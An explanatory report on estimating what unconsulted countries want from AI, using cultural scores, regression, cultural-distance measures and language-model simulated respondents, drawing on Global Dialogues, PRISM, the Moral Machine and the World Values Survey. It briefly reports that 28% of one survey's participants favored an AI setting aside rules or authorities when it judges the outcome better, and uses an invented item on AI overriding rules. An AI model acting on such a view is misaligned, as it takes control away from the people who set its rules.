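# Estimating what unconsulted countries want from AI: cultural proxies and simulated respondents

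## Which publics have been asked about AI, and what filling a gap involves

Developers of AI systems must decide how their systems behave, including which requests a chatbot refuses, whether it takes sides in a moral dispute, and whether it may break a rule to get a better result. Over the past decade, researchers and nonprofits have begun asking the public these questions, sometimes in dozens of countries at once, and passing the answers on to companies and governments. These consultations have hundreds of respondents from some countries, three or four from others, and none from many. A country is unconsulted if a given consultation asked nobody there, or too few people for their answers to be usable.

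Two methods might fill these gaps without new fieldwork. A researcher can predict a country's answers from its known cultural values and the answers of similar countries. Or the researcher can prompt a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to answer as that country's people would. Both methods produce imputations, which are estimates of missing answers made from other data.

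### Who has answered so far

The most regular of the consultations is Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works to bring public input into AI development, launched in February 2025. Participants come through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. According to the series' introductory page, *Global Dialogues*, they spend 15 to 60 minutes on questions that AI companies, governments and civil society groups can help write. *Democracy and AI*, the organization's own review of its year, reports six rounds in 2025 with over 10,000 participants across more than 70 countries. It highlights that 28% of participants thought an AI should set aside rules or authorities when it judges that doing so would turn out better.

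A wave-by-wave count gives a lower total. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists seven waves of 971 to 1,280 people, about 7,500 in all, with roughly 55 to 65 countries in each. Hadfield works for the project, so the lower count comes from within it, and the two totals may count different things. The smaller total is safer to use, and it implies about 18 people per country per wave. Even if those 18 were chosen at random, a percentage near 50 would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated cross-national survey that uses probability sampling, averages about 1,400 people per country, which brings the margin under 3 points.

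Hadfield and Konya also measured how closely the Global Dialogues samples match the world's population. They sort the world into 2,699 cells by country, gender and age group, and compare each cell's share of the sample, p, with its share of the world's population, q. Their index is 1 − ½ Σ|p − q|, so a perfect match scores 1. The seven waves average 0.34, while even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could reach only about 0.79. Pollsters usually correct a lopsided sample by weighting. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 1% of the sample, each of its members counts ten times. This adds noise, because a few people then represent many. After weighting, an average wave of 1,075 people carries about as much information as a random sample of 189. Weighting can't help with cells that have no respondents, which are the ones imputation tries to fill.

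*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study from late 2023 that had fewer participants but asked each of them to do more. Its 1,500 participants wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave, then conversed with some of 21 language models and rated the replies. PRISM is usually described as covering 75 countries, but those are the countries where participants were born. They lived in 38, and 726 of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, where the team wanted samples that matched the census. Nine participants were born in India, four in China and one in Brazil, and none lived in any of those countries. The recruitment pool explains much of this. When the team searched Prolific for fluent English speakers who still lived in their country of birth, all 6,584 it found in Africa were in South Africa.

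The Moral Machine reached far more people on a much narrower question. It is an online game, opened in June 2016, in which players decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, reports nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. When the team grouped countries by their preferences, it left out 103 that had fewer than 100 respondents. The other 130 had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. All respondents were self-selected.

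In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) reanalyze the instructions that PRISM's participants wrote. They observe that direct cross-cultural studies of what people want from AI remain scarce, and that most of the evidence concerns attitudes and trust. The many polls on these topics can make coverage look better than it is, because knowing whether people trust AI is not enough to know what they want it to do.

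### What a missing country leaves to work with

Nigerians have been surveyed about their values, but PRISM included only 19 people born in Nigeria and none living there. The WVS has interviewed Nigerians, so Awad and colleagues could include the country when they compared Moral Machine answers with a measure of cultural distance built from that survey. Anyone estimating what people in such a country want from AI has good data on their other views, but needs some reason to believe that those views carry over to AI. Much of Africa may be in a similar position. Hadfield and Konya report that the ninth round of Afrobarometer, a survey of African publics, covered 53,444 people in 39 countries.

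In a country with 101 Moral Machine players, people did answer the AI question, but they were few and self-selected. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population that takes an interest in driverless cars. More players of the same sort would reduce the random error but not the skew. A method can still use such answers as a starting point to adjust with other data, or as a rough check on an estimate made another way. It would be a mistake to treat them as the truth that an estimate has to match.

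The hardest gaps to fill are countries with almost no survey record of any kind. Many countries also lack cultural data. Of the 130 countries with a usable number of players, Awad and colleagues could relate players' choices to individualism, a standard cultural score, in only 87, and the cultural distance measure covered only 72. For a country with neither cultural scores nor respondents, the remaining sources are economic statistics, geography, language, religion, and whatever a language model learned about the place from its training text. That text probably contains little about countries where few people are online. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) found that models did worse in poorer and less digitally connected countries, which often lack surveys too.

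### The two methods

Cultural scores place countries on numerical scales of values. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede derived his from questionnaires that IBM employees in many countries filled in around 1970. His individualism score runs from roughly 0 to 100 and is higher for societies that give more weight to the individual over the group. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the WVS, and reduced questions whose answers tend to go together to two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on topics such as religion, national pride and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on topics such as trust in other people and tolerance of homosexuality. A country's position on each axis is the average of its respondents' positions, so it doesn't describe any particular person. None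 of the underlying questions is about AI.

A cultural proxy uses these scores, or the answers of culturally close countries, in place of a country's own answers. In the simplest version, the researcher fits a line to the consulted countries, estimated answer = a + b × score, choosing a and b so that the line passes as close as possible to the real national averages. Putting an unconsulted country's score into the formula then gives its estimate. Real applications would use several scores at once, perhaps with national income added. Alternatively, the researcher averages the answers from the few consulted countries with the most similar scores. Both methods need a score for the unconsulted country and enough consulted countries to learn from. They also assume that the pattern among consulted countries holds for unconsulted ones.

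Simulated respondents are answers that a language model gives when prompted to answer as the people of a country, or to predict their answers. The prompt may contain only the country's name, called a country label, or it may describe a person by details such as age, job, religion or stated values, which is called a persona. The researcher then repeats the question over many personas and counts the answers, or asks the model directly what percentage of the country would choose each option. The method is attractive because it doesn't strictly require a survey of the country, though the prompt can include real answers to other questions where they exist. Researchers were comparing model answers with national survey answers by June 2023, when Anthropic's *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduced a dataset of cross-national survey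 questions and a measure of similarity for each country.

### What an estimate can aim at

The most obvious thing to estimate is a country's average answer, or the share of its people who agree with something. A developer who wants to know whether most people in a country would accept some AI behavior needs an accurate estimate of this kind. One could also estimate the country's rank among other countries. Rank is less informative, but it is enough for some purposes, such as choosing to hold the next real consultation in a country where opinion is probably unusual.

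An estimate can also target the spread of answers within the country. Two publics can both average 5 on a ten-point scale, one because nearly everyone picked 5 and the other because half picked 1 and half picked 9, and they might well need different AI policies. The hardest target is how a particular person, given their age and beliefs, would have answered. A simulation can get the national percentages right but assign the answers to the wrong people, and so get breakdowns by age or religion wrong.

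These targets can conflict, as survey statisticians have long known from handling skipped questions. Filling every blank with the average answer keeps the typical error small but erases much of the disagreement. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes imputation, which should restore the overall structure of a dataset, from accurate prediction. It judges language models by the standards of multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values so that the variation between versions shows how uncertain the filling is. Over more than 5 million imputed responses from four opinion surveys, the best use of a language model was at most competitive with ordinary statistical methods. However, these respondents had skipped only single questions, and a person's other answers are informative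 about the missing one, whereas a country where nobody was interviewed has no other answers to use.

### Three measures and an invented example

Suppose a survey asks people in three countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how acceptable it is for an AI system to override a rule to get a better outcome, and a language model simulates the same survey. The figures below are invented. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average.

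| Country | Real average | Estimated average | Gap | Real standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Between-country correlation captures, for one question, how closely the estimated averages follow the real ones across countries. It runs from −1 to 1. Here it is a perfect 1, because the estimates put A lowest and C highest and rise in even steps, just as the real averages do. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gaps, whatever their direction: (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2 points, which is large on a ten-point scale. The midpoint of the scale is 5.5, so the publics of A and B lean against letting the AI override the rule, while the estimates have all three countries leaning in favor. Anyone who relied on the correlation alone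 would have called this method flawless and misread two countries out of three. (Three countries can also fall into only six orders, so pure guessing gets the ranking right one time in six.)

Estimates can also be close to the real values but rank countries in the wrong order. If the real averages were 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 and the estimates 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9, the mean absolute error would be only 0.13, but the correlation would be −1. Where countries barely differ, giving each one the world average looks accurate but provides no information about any particular country. It therefore helps to publish both figures, as Powdthavee and Geiger do for a question on how willing people think others are to pay for climate action. Across 125 countries, their models came within about 5 percentage points on average, with a correlation of .77.

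Neither figure reflects the dispersion ratio in the last column, which is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means that the two sets of answers are equally spread out. In country A the ratio is 0.4, so the simulated respondents disagree with one another far less than the real ones do. This would be a fault even if the estimated average were exactly right.

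### Whether anyone has done it

Imputing an unconsulted country's answers from cultural proxies or simulated respondents has been proposed and tested, but no published consultation on AI appears to have done it. Organizers have handled gaps in simpler ways. Awad and colleagues dropped countries with few players, and Kirk and colleagues set quotas to balance the world's regions. The Collective Intelligence Project planned to survey people in more countries of the Global South through Global Dialogues in 2026.

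The Collective Intelligence Project has also come closest to the alternative, simulating a public's answers instead of collecting them. Agnew, its research director, describes using Global Dialogues answers as the ground truth for checking models that simulate communities, and the organization's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* turns this into a standard test. But the groups in that test have already answered, so the model's predictions don't fill in for missing answers. The framework also proposes that institutions might one day use well-tested models to explore policy and look for consensus.

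Claims of wider use are harder to verify. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reported that public institutions were increasingly using AI to predict how communities would react to policy, such as how rural voters would react to climate legislation. It named no government that had done so and no decision based on the results.

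## Predicting a country's answer from its cultural scores

This example is invented because there is no published case to follow. Suppose organizers asked people in five countries whether a chatbot should refuse a certain request, and now want to estimate the results for countries they did not survey. Each country has a score on one cultural dimension, where 0 is the world average.

| Country | Cultural score | Share who want a refusal |
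|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 40% |
| Q | −0.5 | 52% |
| R | 0 | 50% |
| S | 0.5 | 63% |
| T | 1 | 60% |

The example only makes sense if each country had at least a few hundred respondents. With the 18 or so people per country in a wave of Global Dialogues, the margin of error would be as large as the entire gap between P and S. The cultural scores can also be unreliable. According to *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems*, one widely used set of individualism scores combines Hofstede's numbers with ratings by a single expert, Harry Triandis, for countries Hofstede didn't cover. An organizer who used that set might be predicting a country's AI answer from one person's estimate of its individualism.

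The organizers should also choose the score before they look at the answers. With only five countries, many scores will match the answers by chance. If the organizers tried ten scores unrelated to chatbots or to one another, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed the usual test of statistical significance.

### Fitting a line and putting an interval around it

Least squares, the standard way to choose a and b in the line estimate = a + b × score, makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible:

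b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

a = ȳ − b × x̄

Here x is a consulted country's score, y is its answer, and a bar marks an average. The average score is 0 and the average answer is 53%. The top of the fraction is 25.5 and the bottom is 2.5, so b is 10.2 and a is 53. Each extra point of score goes with about ten more people in a hundred wanting the refusal. The estimate is 53% for an unconsulted country with a score of 0 and 73% for one with a score of 2.

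Neither number means much without a range around it. The usual 95% prediction interval is

estimate ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

where x₀ is the unconsulted country's score and n is the number of consulted countries. The quantity s is the typical distance between the real answers and the line, about 4.8 points here. The multiplier t is close to 2 when there are many countries, but with five it is 3.18, because five points give only a rough idea of how large s really is.

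The 1 under the root allows for the unconsulted country's departure from the line. The 1/n allows for error in the line's height, and the last term allows for error in its slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance between the unconsulted country's score and the average consulted score. For a country with a score of 0, that term is 0, the sum is 1.2, and the interval is about ±17 points, or 36% to 70%. For a country with a score of 2, the sum is 1 + 0.2 + 4/2.5 = 2.8, and the interval is about ±25 points, or 48% to 99%.

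An error in the slope matters most for countries with extreme cultural scores. Data from five countries give only a loose estimate of the slope, somewhere between 0.6 and 19.8. Every line in that range passes through 53% at a score of 0, so the slope hardly affects predictions for countries near that score. At a score of 2, the flattest line predicts 54% and the steepest predicts 93%.

Consulting more countries would narrow both intervals, but for this question not much below ±9 points, because the 1 under the root stays however many countries take part. With fifty countries, ten at each of the five scores and just as scattered around the line, the interval would be about ±10 points at a score of 0 and only slightly wider at 2. Narrowing it much below ±9 would take a better predictor.

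The choice of countries matters as much as their number. If all five had scores between −0.2 and 0.2, Σ(x − x̄)² would be tiny and the estimate for a country at 2 would be too imprecise to be much use. Countries in real consultations tend to have similar scores. Nearly half of PRISM's participants, for example, lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, which score alike on most cultural measures. As a result, the countries that most need an estimate often have the widest intervals.

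Even the wide interval is too narrow for a country at 2, because the formula assumes that the line stays straight beyond T, the highest-scoring consulted country. If support for refusals levels off at 60%, the 73% estimate is wrong, and the five answers would give no sign of it. The straight line would also pass 100% at a score of about 4.6. Statisticians avoid impossible percentages by fitting the line to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share in favor, and converting the result back. For the country at 2, this gives 72% instead of 73%. The method keeps predictions below 100% but doesn't show whether the trend continues beyond T.

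### Averaging over similar countries

A more cautious method skips the line and averages the answers of the consulted countries, giving more weight to those that are culturally closer:

estimate = Σ(w × y) / Σw, with w = 2^(−d/h)

Here d is the cultural distance between the unconsulted country and a consulted one, and h is the distance at which a consulted country's weight halves. Many other weighting rules would work, but this one is easy to calculate by hand. With h = 0.5 and the gap in scores as the distance, the weights of P to T for a country at 0 are in the proportion 1, 2, 4, 2, 1, and the estimate is 53%, the same as the line's estimate. For a country at 2, the proportions are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and the estimate is 58%, which is 15 points below the line's.

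This gap arises because an average always falls between the lowest and highest answers that go into it. However extreme a country's score, its estimate stays between 40% and 63%. This prevents wild extrapolation, but it also means the estimate will be wrong for any country whose public holds a more extreme view than every public already asked. The choice of h involves a similar trade-off. A very small h copies the answer of the nearest country, and a very large one gives every country the average of all five.

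The plain regional average is simpler still. Take the m consulted countries in the same region and treat them equally:

estimate = (1/m) × Σy

If P and Q belong to one region and R, S and T to another, an unconsulted country gets an estimate of 46% or 58%, depending on its region. This method doesn't use the country's own cultural score, so it is the only one of the three that works for a country without one. Researchers have measured how close regional averages come to real survey results in Europe, where many neighboring countries have been surveyed.

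With few neighbors, the result depends heavily on which ones took part. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people to three versions of the trolley problem, in which one can sacrifice one person to save five. Earlier studies had often compared the United States with China or Japan and concluded that people in Eastern countries accept the sacrifice less. The larger sample agreed, but it also put the United States among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan among the least accepting Eastern ones. An organizer with only those three countries to go on would exaggerate the difference between the two regions and pass the error on to every estimate. (The players were volunteers, and the team estimates that a third of them were young, college-educated men.)

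### Leaving out each country in turn

The prediction interval relies on assumptions, so organizers also need a check that uses real answers. In a leave-one-country-out test, they hide P's answer, refit the method on Q, R, S and T, predict P's answer, and repeat this for each of the other countries. The table shows the results for the invented countries. Its last column is a benchmark that predicts each country's answer as the average of the other four, without using cultural scores.

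| Country left out | Real answer | Fitted line | Weighted by closeness | Regional average | Average of other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 47.0 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 56.3 |
| Q | 52% | 46.1 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| R | 50% | 53.8 | 55.0 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| S | 63% | 56.0 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 50.5 |
| T | 60% | 68.0 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 51.3 |
| Mean absolute error | | 6.3 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

When the line is fitted to all five countries, it misses their answers by an average of 3.6 points, and the between-country correlation is 0.89. On countries left out of the fit, the average miss rises to 6.3 points and the correlation drops to about 0.68. The left-out figures are the ones worth publishing, because any method looks better on the countries used to build it.

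Using the cultural scores reduces the average error to 6.3 points, a modest improvement on the 8.5 points of the benchmark, which ignores culture. The regional average does worse than the benchmark because each region has only two or three countries, so the prediction for a left-out country relies on just one or two others. Five countries are too few to choose between the line and the weighted average, whose errors differ by half a point.

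Like the interval, this test can't show how well the method works for a kind of country that nobody consulted. P and T, at the ends of the range, have two of the line's three largest errors, but neither is nearly as far from the others as a country with a score of 2 would be. A stricter version of the test leaves out a whole region at a time, so that Sweden's answer isn't used to predict Norway's. This is closer to the situation organizers face when they have consulted no one in an entire part of the world.

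### Measuring cultural distance with the fixation index

A single score is a crude measure of how close two countries are, so researchers often combine several using a formula that Kogut and Singh published in 1988. It squares the gap between the two countries on each of Hofstede's dimensions, divides each result by that dimension's variance across countries, and averages them. Because the formula uses only national averages, it misses how much people within each country differ. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) give the example of Brazil and Turkey in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*. The two countries have individualism scores of 38 and 37 and similar scores on most of the other dimensions, yet Brazilians differ from one another in their beliefs far more than Turks do.

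Muthukrishna and colleagues instead borrow the fixation index from population genetics, where it measures how separate two populations are. Biologists compare how common each gene variant is in the two populations. The team treats each WVS question as the location of a gene and each possible answer as a variant. For one question, the index is

F = (H_T − H_G) / H_T

where H_G is the chance that two random people from the same country give different answers, and H_T is the same chance for two people drawn from both countries mixed together. Suppose that a third of country A and two thirds of country B say yes to a question. Within either country, two people disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In the mixture half say yes, so two people disagree with probability 1/2. The index is (1/2 − 4/9) / (1/2), which is about 0.11. It would be 0 if the countries had identical shares of yes,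 and 1 if everyone in A said no and everyone in B said yes. Averaging over all the questions gives the cultural distance between the two countries.

For yes-or-no questions the formula reduces to (p − q)² / [4m(1 − m)], where p and q are the two countries' shares of yes and m is the average of the two. Because the gap between p and q is squared, halving it in the example would cut the index to a quarter, and the team warns against reading an index of 0.6 as twice the distance of 0.3. Squaring also removes the sign, so the index is the same whether A or B is the more favorable country.

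The data came from 170,247 people in 80 countries, interviewed between 2005 and 2014. The team left out demographic questions and questions that only made sense in one region. It also merged answers such as "strongly agree" and "agree", because people in some countries choose extreme options more readily whatever the question. Merging can make two countries look more similar than they are when both lean the same way but one leans much more strongly. The results don't depend much on particular questions. When the team dropped half of them at random, the new distances from the United States correlated at 0.95 with the originals, and those from China at 0.87.

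On this measure Canada is 0.026 from the United States, Great Britain 0.046, Mexico 0.077, Japan 0.115, Norway 0.124, China 0.150 and Egypt, the furthest, 0.234. Two countries can be about equally far from the United States and still be far from each other. Sweden is about as far from the United States as Colombia is, and the same is true of their distances from China, but the two are 0.261 apart, more than the distance between the United States and any country on the list. A published scale of distances from the United States is therefore the wrong input for a closeness-weighted average. The organizer needs the distance between the unconsulted country and each consulted one, which the team's code can compute. An online version, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural and Psychological Distance*, handles up to 63 countries and can restrict the comparison to a topic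 such as law or politics.

What a cultural distance can predict also depends on the reference country. Distance from the United States correlates at −0.51 with Hofstede's individualism and −0.53 with how often people return a lost wallet containing no money. For distance from China, the correlations are −0.02 and 0.32. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that Americans may be psychological outliers, or that Western researchers may have mostly measured the traits that set their own societies apart. Both could be true. If the second explanation is right, familiar cultural scores could be poor predictors of answers to AI questions on which non-Western publics differ from one another.

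Distances between countries can also hide differences within them. Muthukrishna and colleagues computed the index between regions of the same country and found an average of 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China and 0.11 in India. The average gap between two Indian regions is about as large as the gap between the United States and Ecuador, but a single estimate for India would give all its regions the same number.

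Other researchers have since updated or varied the measure. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* adds WVS answers collected up to 2017. *Machine Learning Culture* replaces the index with a classifier, a program trained to guess which of two countries a respondent comes from. The more often it is right, the further apart the countries are culturally. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* estimates similarity from the food and drink interests of Facebook users and compares it with the Inglehart-Welzel map. Such data might one day supply distances for countries with no values survey, although they cover only Facebook users.

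### What the Moral Machine shows about real countries

The Moral Machine provides data on whether culturally close countries want similar things from machines. Awad and colleagues described each country by nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old or people crossing legally over jaywalkers. Each preference is a difference in probabilities. Worldwide, for example, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. The team grouped the 130 countries with enough players by how similar their nine preferences were.

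The countries fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other countries of Confucian heritage, along with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines most of Latin America with France and some territories formerly under French rule. Players in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets than players in the other two, and a stronger preference for sparing women and physically fit people. All three clusters had about the same moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally. The clusters barely changed when the team included only players who had never opened the written descriptions, so translation probably didn't cause them.

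Awad and colleagues sorted the countries into nine groups and compared them with the nine cultural zones of the Inglehart-Welzel map. When each group is labelled with its most common zone, 59% of countries get the right label. When each group must be matched to a different zone, the figure is 54%. Both are far better than random grouping would give, but about four countries in ten were still placed in a group labelled with another zone. Brazil was grouped with Poland, Russia and Ukraine, apart from most of Latin America. Vietnam was grouped with the United States and the United Kingdom, although on Muthukrishna and colleagues' measure it is closer to China (0.057) than to any other country and far from the United States (0.182). An estimate for Vietnam that weighted countries by cultural closeness would have relied heavily on Chinese answers and probably been wrong. The data don't show whether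 the reason is cultural or whether the Vietnamese who play an online game about self-driving cars are unlike other Vietnamese.

Awad and colleagues also related single preferences to single country scores. They reported rank correlations, which compare the order of countries on two lists and ignore the size of the gaps between countries.

| Country measure | Stronger preference for sparing | Rank correlation | Countries |
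|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | the larger group | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Income inequality | people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| GDP per person (log) | people crossing legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | people crossing legally | 0.30 | 122 |

Players in countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because they see rules broken more often. Players in countries with more unequal incomes treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Most of these links run in the direction the researchers expected, which suggests that even self-selected players' answers contain some information about their countries.

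They are weak for prediction, however. A regression leaves √(1 − r²) of the original scatter around its line, where r is the correlation. If a rank correlation is treated as an ordinary one, 0.50 leaves 87% of the scatter, so knowing a country's individualism score would narrow the interval around its estimate by only about 13%. Knowing its rule-of-law score would narrow it by about 5%. The five invented countries had a correlation of 0.89, much stronger than any in this table. Several scores together could do better than one, but they overlap, since rich countries tend to be both individualistic and well governed. These figures also describe only countries that were in the analysis, so they don't show whether the link holds in a country left out of it.

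A strong correlation can also depend on one part of the world. In the trolley study, Awad and colleagues found that countries' acceptance of the sacrifice correlated at 0.56 to 0.67 with relational mobility, a measure of how easily people in a society can form new relationships. But only 23 of the 42 countries had a mobility score, and the Asian countries accounted for most of the effect. Among them the correlations ran from 0.83 to 0.95, while the other countries clustered at high mobility and high acceptance. A line fitted to all 23 countries and used to predict an African country's answer would therefore have a slope determined mostly by East and South Asia.

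Awad and colleagues used the Moral Machine data to measure how far each country's nine preferences were from those of the United States, as a straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Across 72 countries, this preference distance had a rank correlation of 0.49 with cultural distance from the United States, measured with an early version of Muthukrishna and colleagues' index. People in culturally closer countries tended to play the game more like Americans. Squaring 0.49 gives about 0.24, so cultural distance accounts for roughly 24% of the variance in countries' ranking by preference distance. A regression on the distances themselves, which also included geographic distance, explained 18% across 65 countries. So at least three quarters of the variation in how far countries are from American preferences comes from other sources, including noise from small samples.

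Even with a correlation of 1, the two distances could indicate only that a country's public probably differs from Americans and by how much, not whether it wants more or less of a given behavior, because both are unsigned. For example, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the others and much stronger in the Southern one, so an Eastern and a Southern country can be equally far from the United States on opposite sides. An organizer told only that a country is 0.15 away would not know whether to move the American figure up or down. To find the direction, the organizer needs either a signed score such as individualism in a regression, or the actual answers of other countries nearby.

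## Whether the link between values and views of AI holds in a new country

An organizer can use a regression on individualism to decide in which direction to adjust an estimate, but that direction is right only if individualism goes with the same views of AI in the unconsulted country as in the consulted ones. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests this assumption directly. It uses provisional data from the eighth wave of the WVS, covering 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples, including Sweden, Japan, Bangladesh and Nigeria.

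The wave includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. 19,389 respondents chose good and 14,414 chose bad. Another 4,730 had not heard of AI, and the rest mostly didn't know or gave no answer. Flanders and Nungsari analyzed the 33,803 people who picked a side. After weighting, 57.4% of them were favorable.

Like the polls on trust in AI, this question doesn't cover how AI should behave. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, argue that general value surveys are imperfect proxies because people's values show up differently in each use of AI. They cite research in which attitudes to military AI differ sharply between countries and marginalized communities sometimes trust medical AI more than expected. So a value that predicts people's broad judgment of AI in every country could still fail to predict their views on what AI should refuse to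 do.

### Optimism about science recurs everywhere

Flanders and Nungsari trained a program that combines many small decision trees and uses 287 other survey fields to predict whether a person called AI good or bad. They removed fields that would reveal the country, such as language and region. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random person who called AI good above a random person who called it bad. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

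The best predictor was the answer to another broad question, whether science and technology make the world better or worse. The team fitted separate models for each country, ten times each on different random splits of the respondents. This item was among the top ten predictors at least once in all 24 countries, and in at least half of the splits in 20 of them. The next most recurrent item, the respondent's gender category, made the top ten in at least half of the splits in only five countries. The rest of each list was unstable, and two runs on the same country typically shared only about four of their top ten predictors.

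People who like technology unsurprisingly like AI, but Flanders and Nungsari argue that the two judgments differ because AI raises its own worries about surveillance, jobs and delegated decisions. The similarity between the two questions helps with prediction anyway. However, neither Hofstede's scores nor the Inglehart-Welzel axes include optimism about science, so an organizer needs a survey that asked about it in the unconsulted country.

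The strength of the link also varies. The team sorted the countries into three groups by their values, without using the AI answers. They then estimated how much the chance of a favorable answer changes when a person's optimism about science rises by one standard deviation.

| Group | Countries | Favorable to AI | Change per standard deviation of science optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | Slightly negative, but too imprecise to tell from zero |
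| Mixed | Ten, including Kenya, Pakistan and Peru | 57.3% | +8.0 points |
| Secular-emancipative | Ten, including Japan, Sweden and the United States | 61.0% | +14.3 points |

An organizer who learned the link from the third group and applied it to Egyptians would be relying on a relationship that isn't clearly present in the Egyptian group.

### Eleven value profiles

Flanders and Nungsari also sorted the respondents themselves into eleven profiles by their answers on religion, family, institutions, resources and other subjects, again leaving out AI. The favorable share ranged from 49.1% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2% among "secular private-choice individualists".

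The profiles in between don't fit the apparent contrast between religious and secular people. Three other religious profiles were at 60 to 61%, and the cosmopolitan secular profile, concentrated partly in Canada and Sweden, was at only 54.1%. The profiles don't explain the differences between countries very well either. If a country's view of AI depended only on its mix of profiles, no country could be much above 62.2%, the share in the most favorable profile, but the four religious-traditional countries average 65.7%. Part of that excess may come from who answered, since the people with an opinion on AI are a more selected part of the public, especially in Indonesia and Egypt.

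Even the direction of a link may depend on a person's other values. Among "secular moderate pluralists", people with more secular views were more favorable to AI, and the result held after a correction for the number of tests. Among "institution-trusting civic joiners", people with more secular views were less favorable, but the evidence was only suggestive. Flanders and Nungsari hypothesize that secular people may welcome AI where it represents distance from inherited authority and distrust it where it takes decisions away from accountable institutions.

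The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it sounds. The overall test for whether the secular link differs between profiles passed in two of three alternative groupings but not in the main one. The profiles also change considerably with the settings of the sorting procedure. Only the variation in the strength of science optimism held up in every check. Still, a secular score is a standard input for a cultural proxy, and an organizer can't be sure that it shifts the estimate in the same direction everywhere.

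### Predicting a country from the other 23

In the leave-one-country-out test, Flanders and Nungsari trained the program on 23 countries and used it to predict the answers of people in the 24th. The average AUC was 0.654 and the median 0.673. Scores for individual countries ranged from 0.482, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.747.

The models fitted separately to each country averaged 0.731. They were trained on fewer than 1,400 people from the country on average, while the transferred models were trained on around 32,000 people from elsewhere. The transferred models still lost a third of the advantage over guessing, so local answers can evidently contain information that a much larger number of foreign answers don't.

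The losses were uneven. Only Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco scored below 0.55, meaning that the relationships learned elsewhere were nearly useless there. The team's separate analysis of values had grouped the same four countries as religious-traditional. Each test left out only one country, so the program predicting Egyptians had learned from Bangladeshis, Indonesians and Moroccans. An organizer who had consulted nobody in the group could hardly expect to do better. But some publics may be hard to predict from any data. The weakest model fitted to a single country reached only 0.535 on that country's own respondents.

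The AUC measures how well a program ranks people within a country, not how accurately it estimates the national share with favorable views of AI. A program could rank Egyptians perfectly and still put the favorable share 20 points too low, or rank them at random and get the share right by luck. Extrapolation assumes that the link between values and AI views transfers to new countries. The test shows that the link doesn't transfer evenly, but the result doesn't give a margin of error for a national estimate.

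### Neighboring nations are not independent cases

A regression across 60 countries treats each one as a separate piece of evidence, even though countries such as Sweden and Norway share so much history that one adds little to what the other shows. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) distinguishes two sources of this overlap. Nearby countries exchange ideas and have similar environments, and countries with a common cultural ancestry inherit similar customs even when they are as distant as Tonga and Tuvalu, which are 1,500 kilometers apart.

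A rough formula gives a sense of the cost. Suppose the consulted countries come in regions of m countries each. Clustering multiplies the variance of the fitted slope by about

1 + (m − 1) × r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is how alike countries in a region are in their cultural scores and r₂ how alike they are in their departures from the line, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With 60 countries in six regions of ten, and both figures at 0.5, the variance is 3.25 times larger, and the 60 countries provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. With both at 0.8 they provide as much as 9. These are realistic values for culture. Claessens and colleagues found that shared ancestry accounts for roughly half of the variation between nations on the traditional-secular axis and roughly 80% on the survival-self-expression axis.

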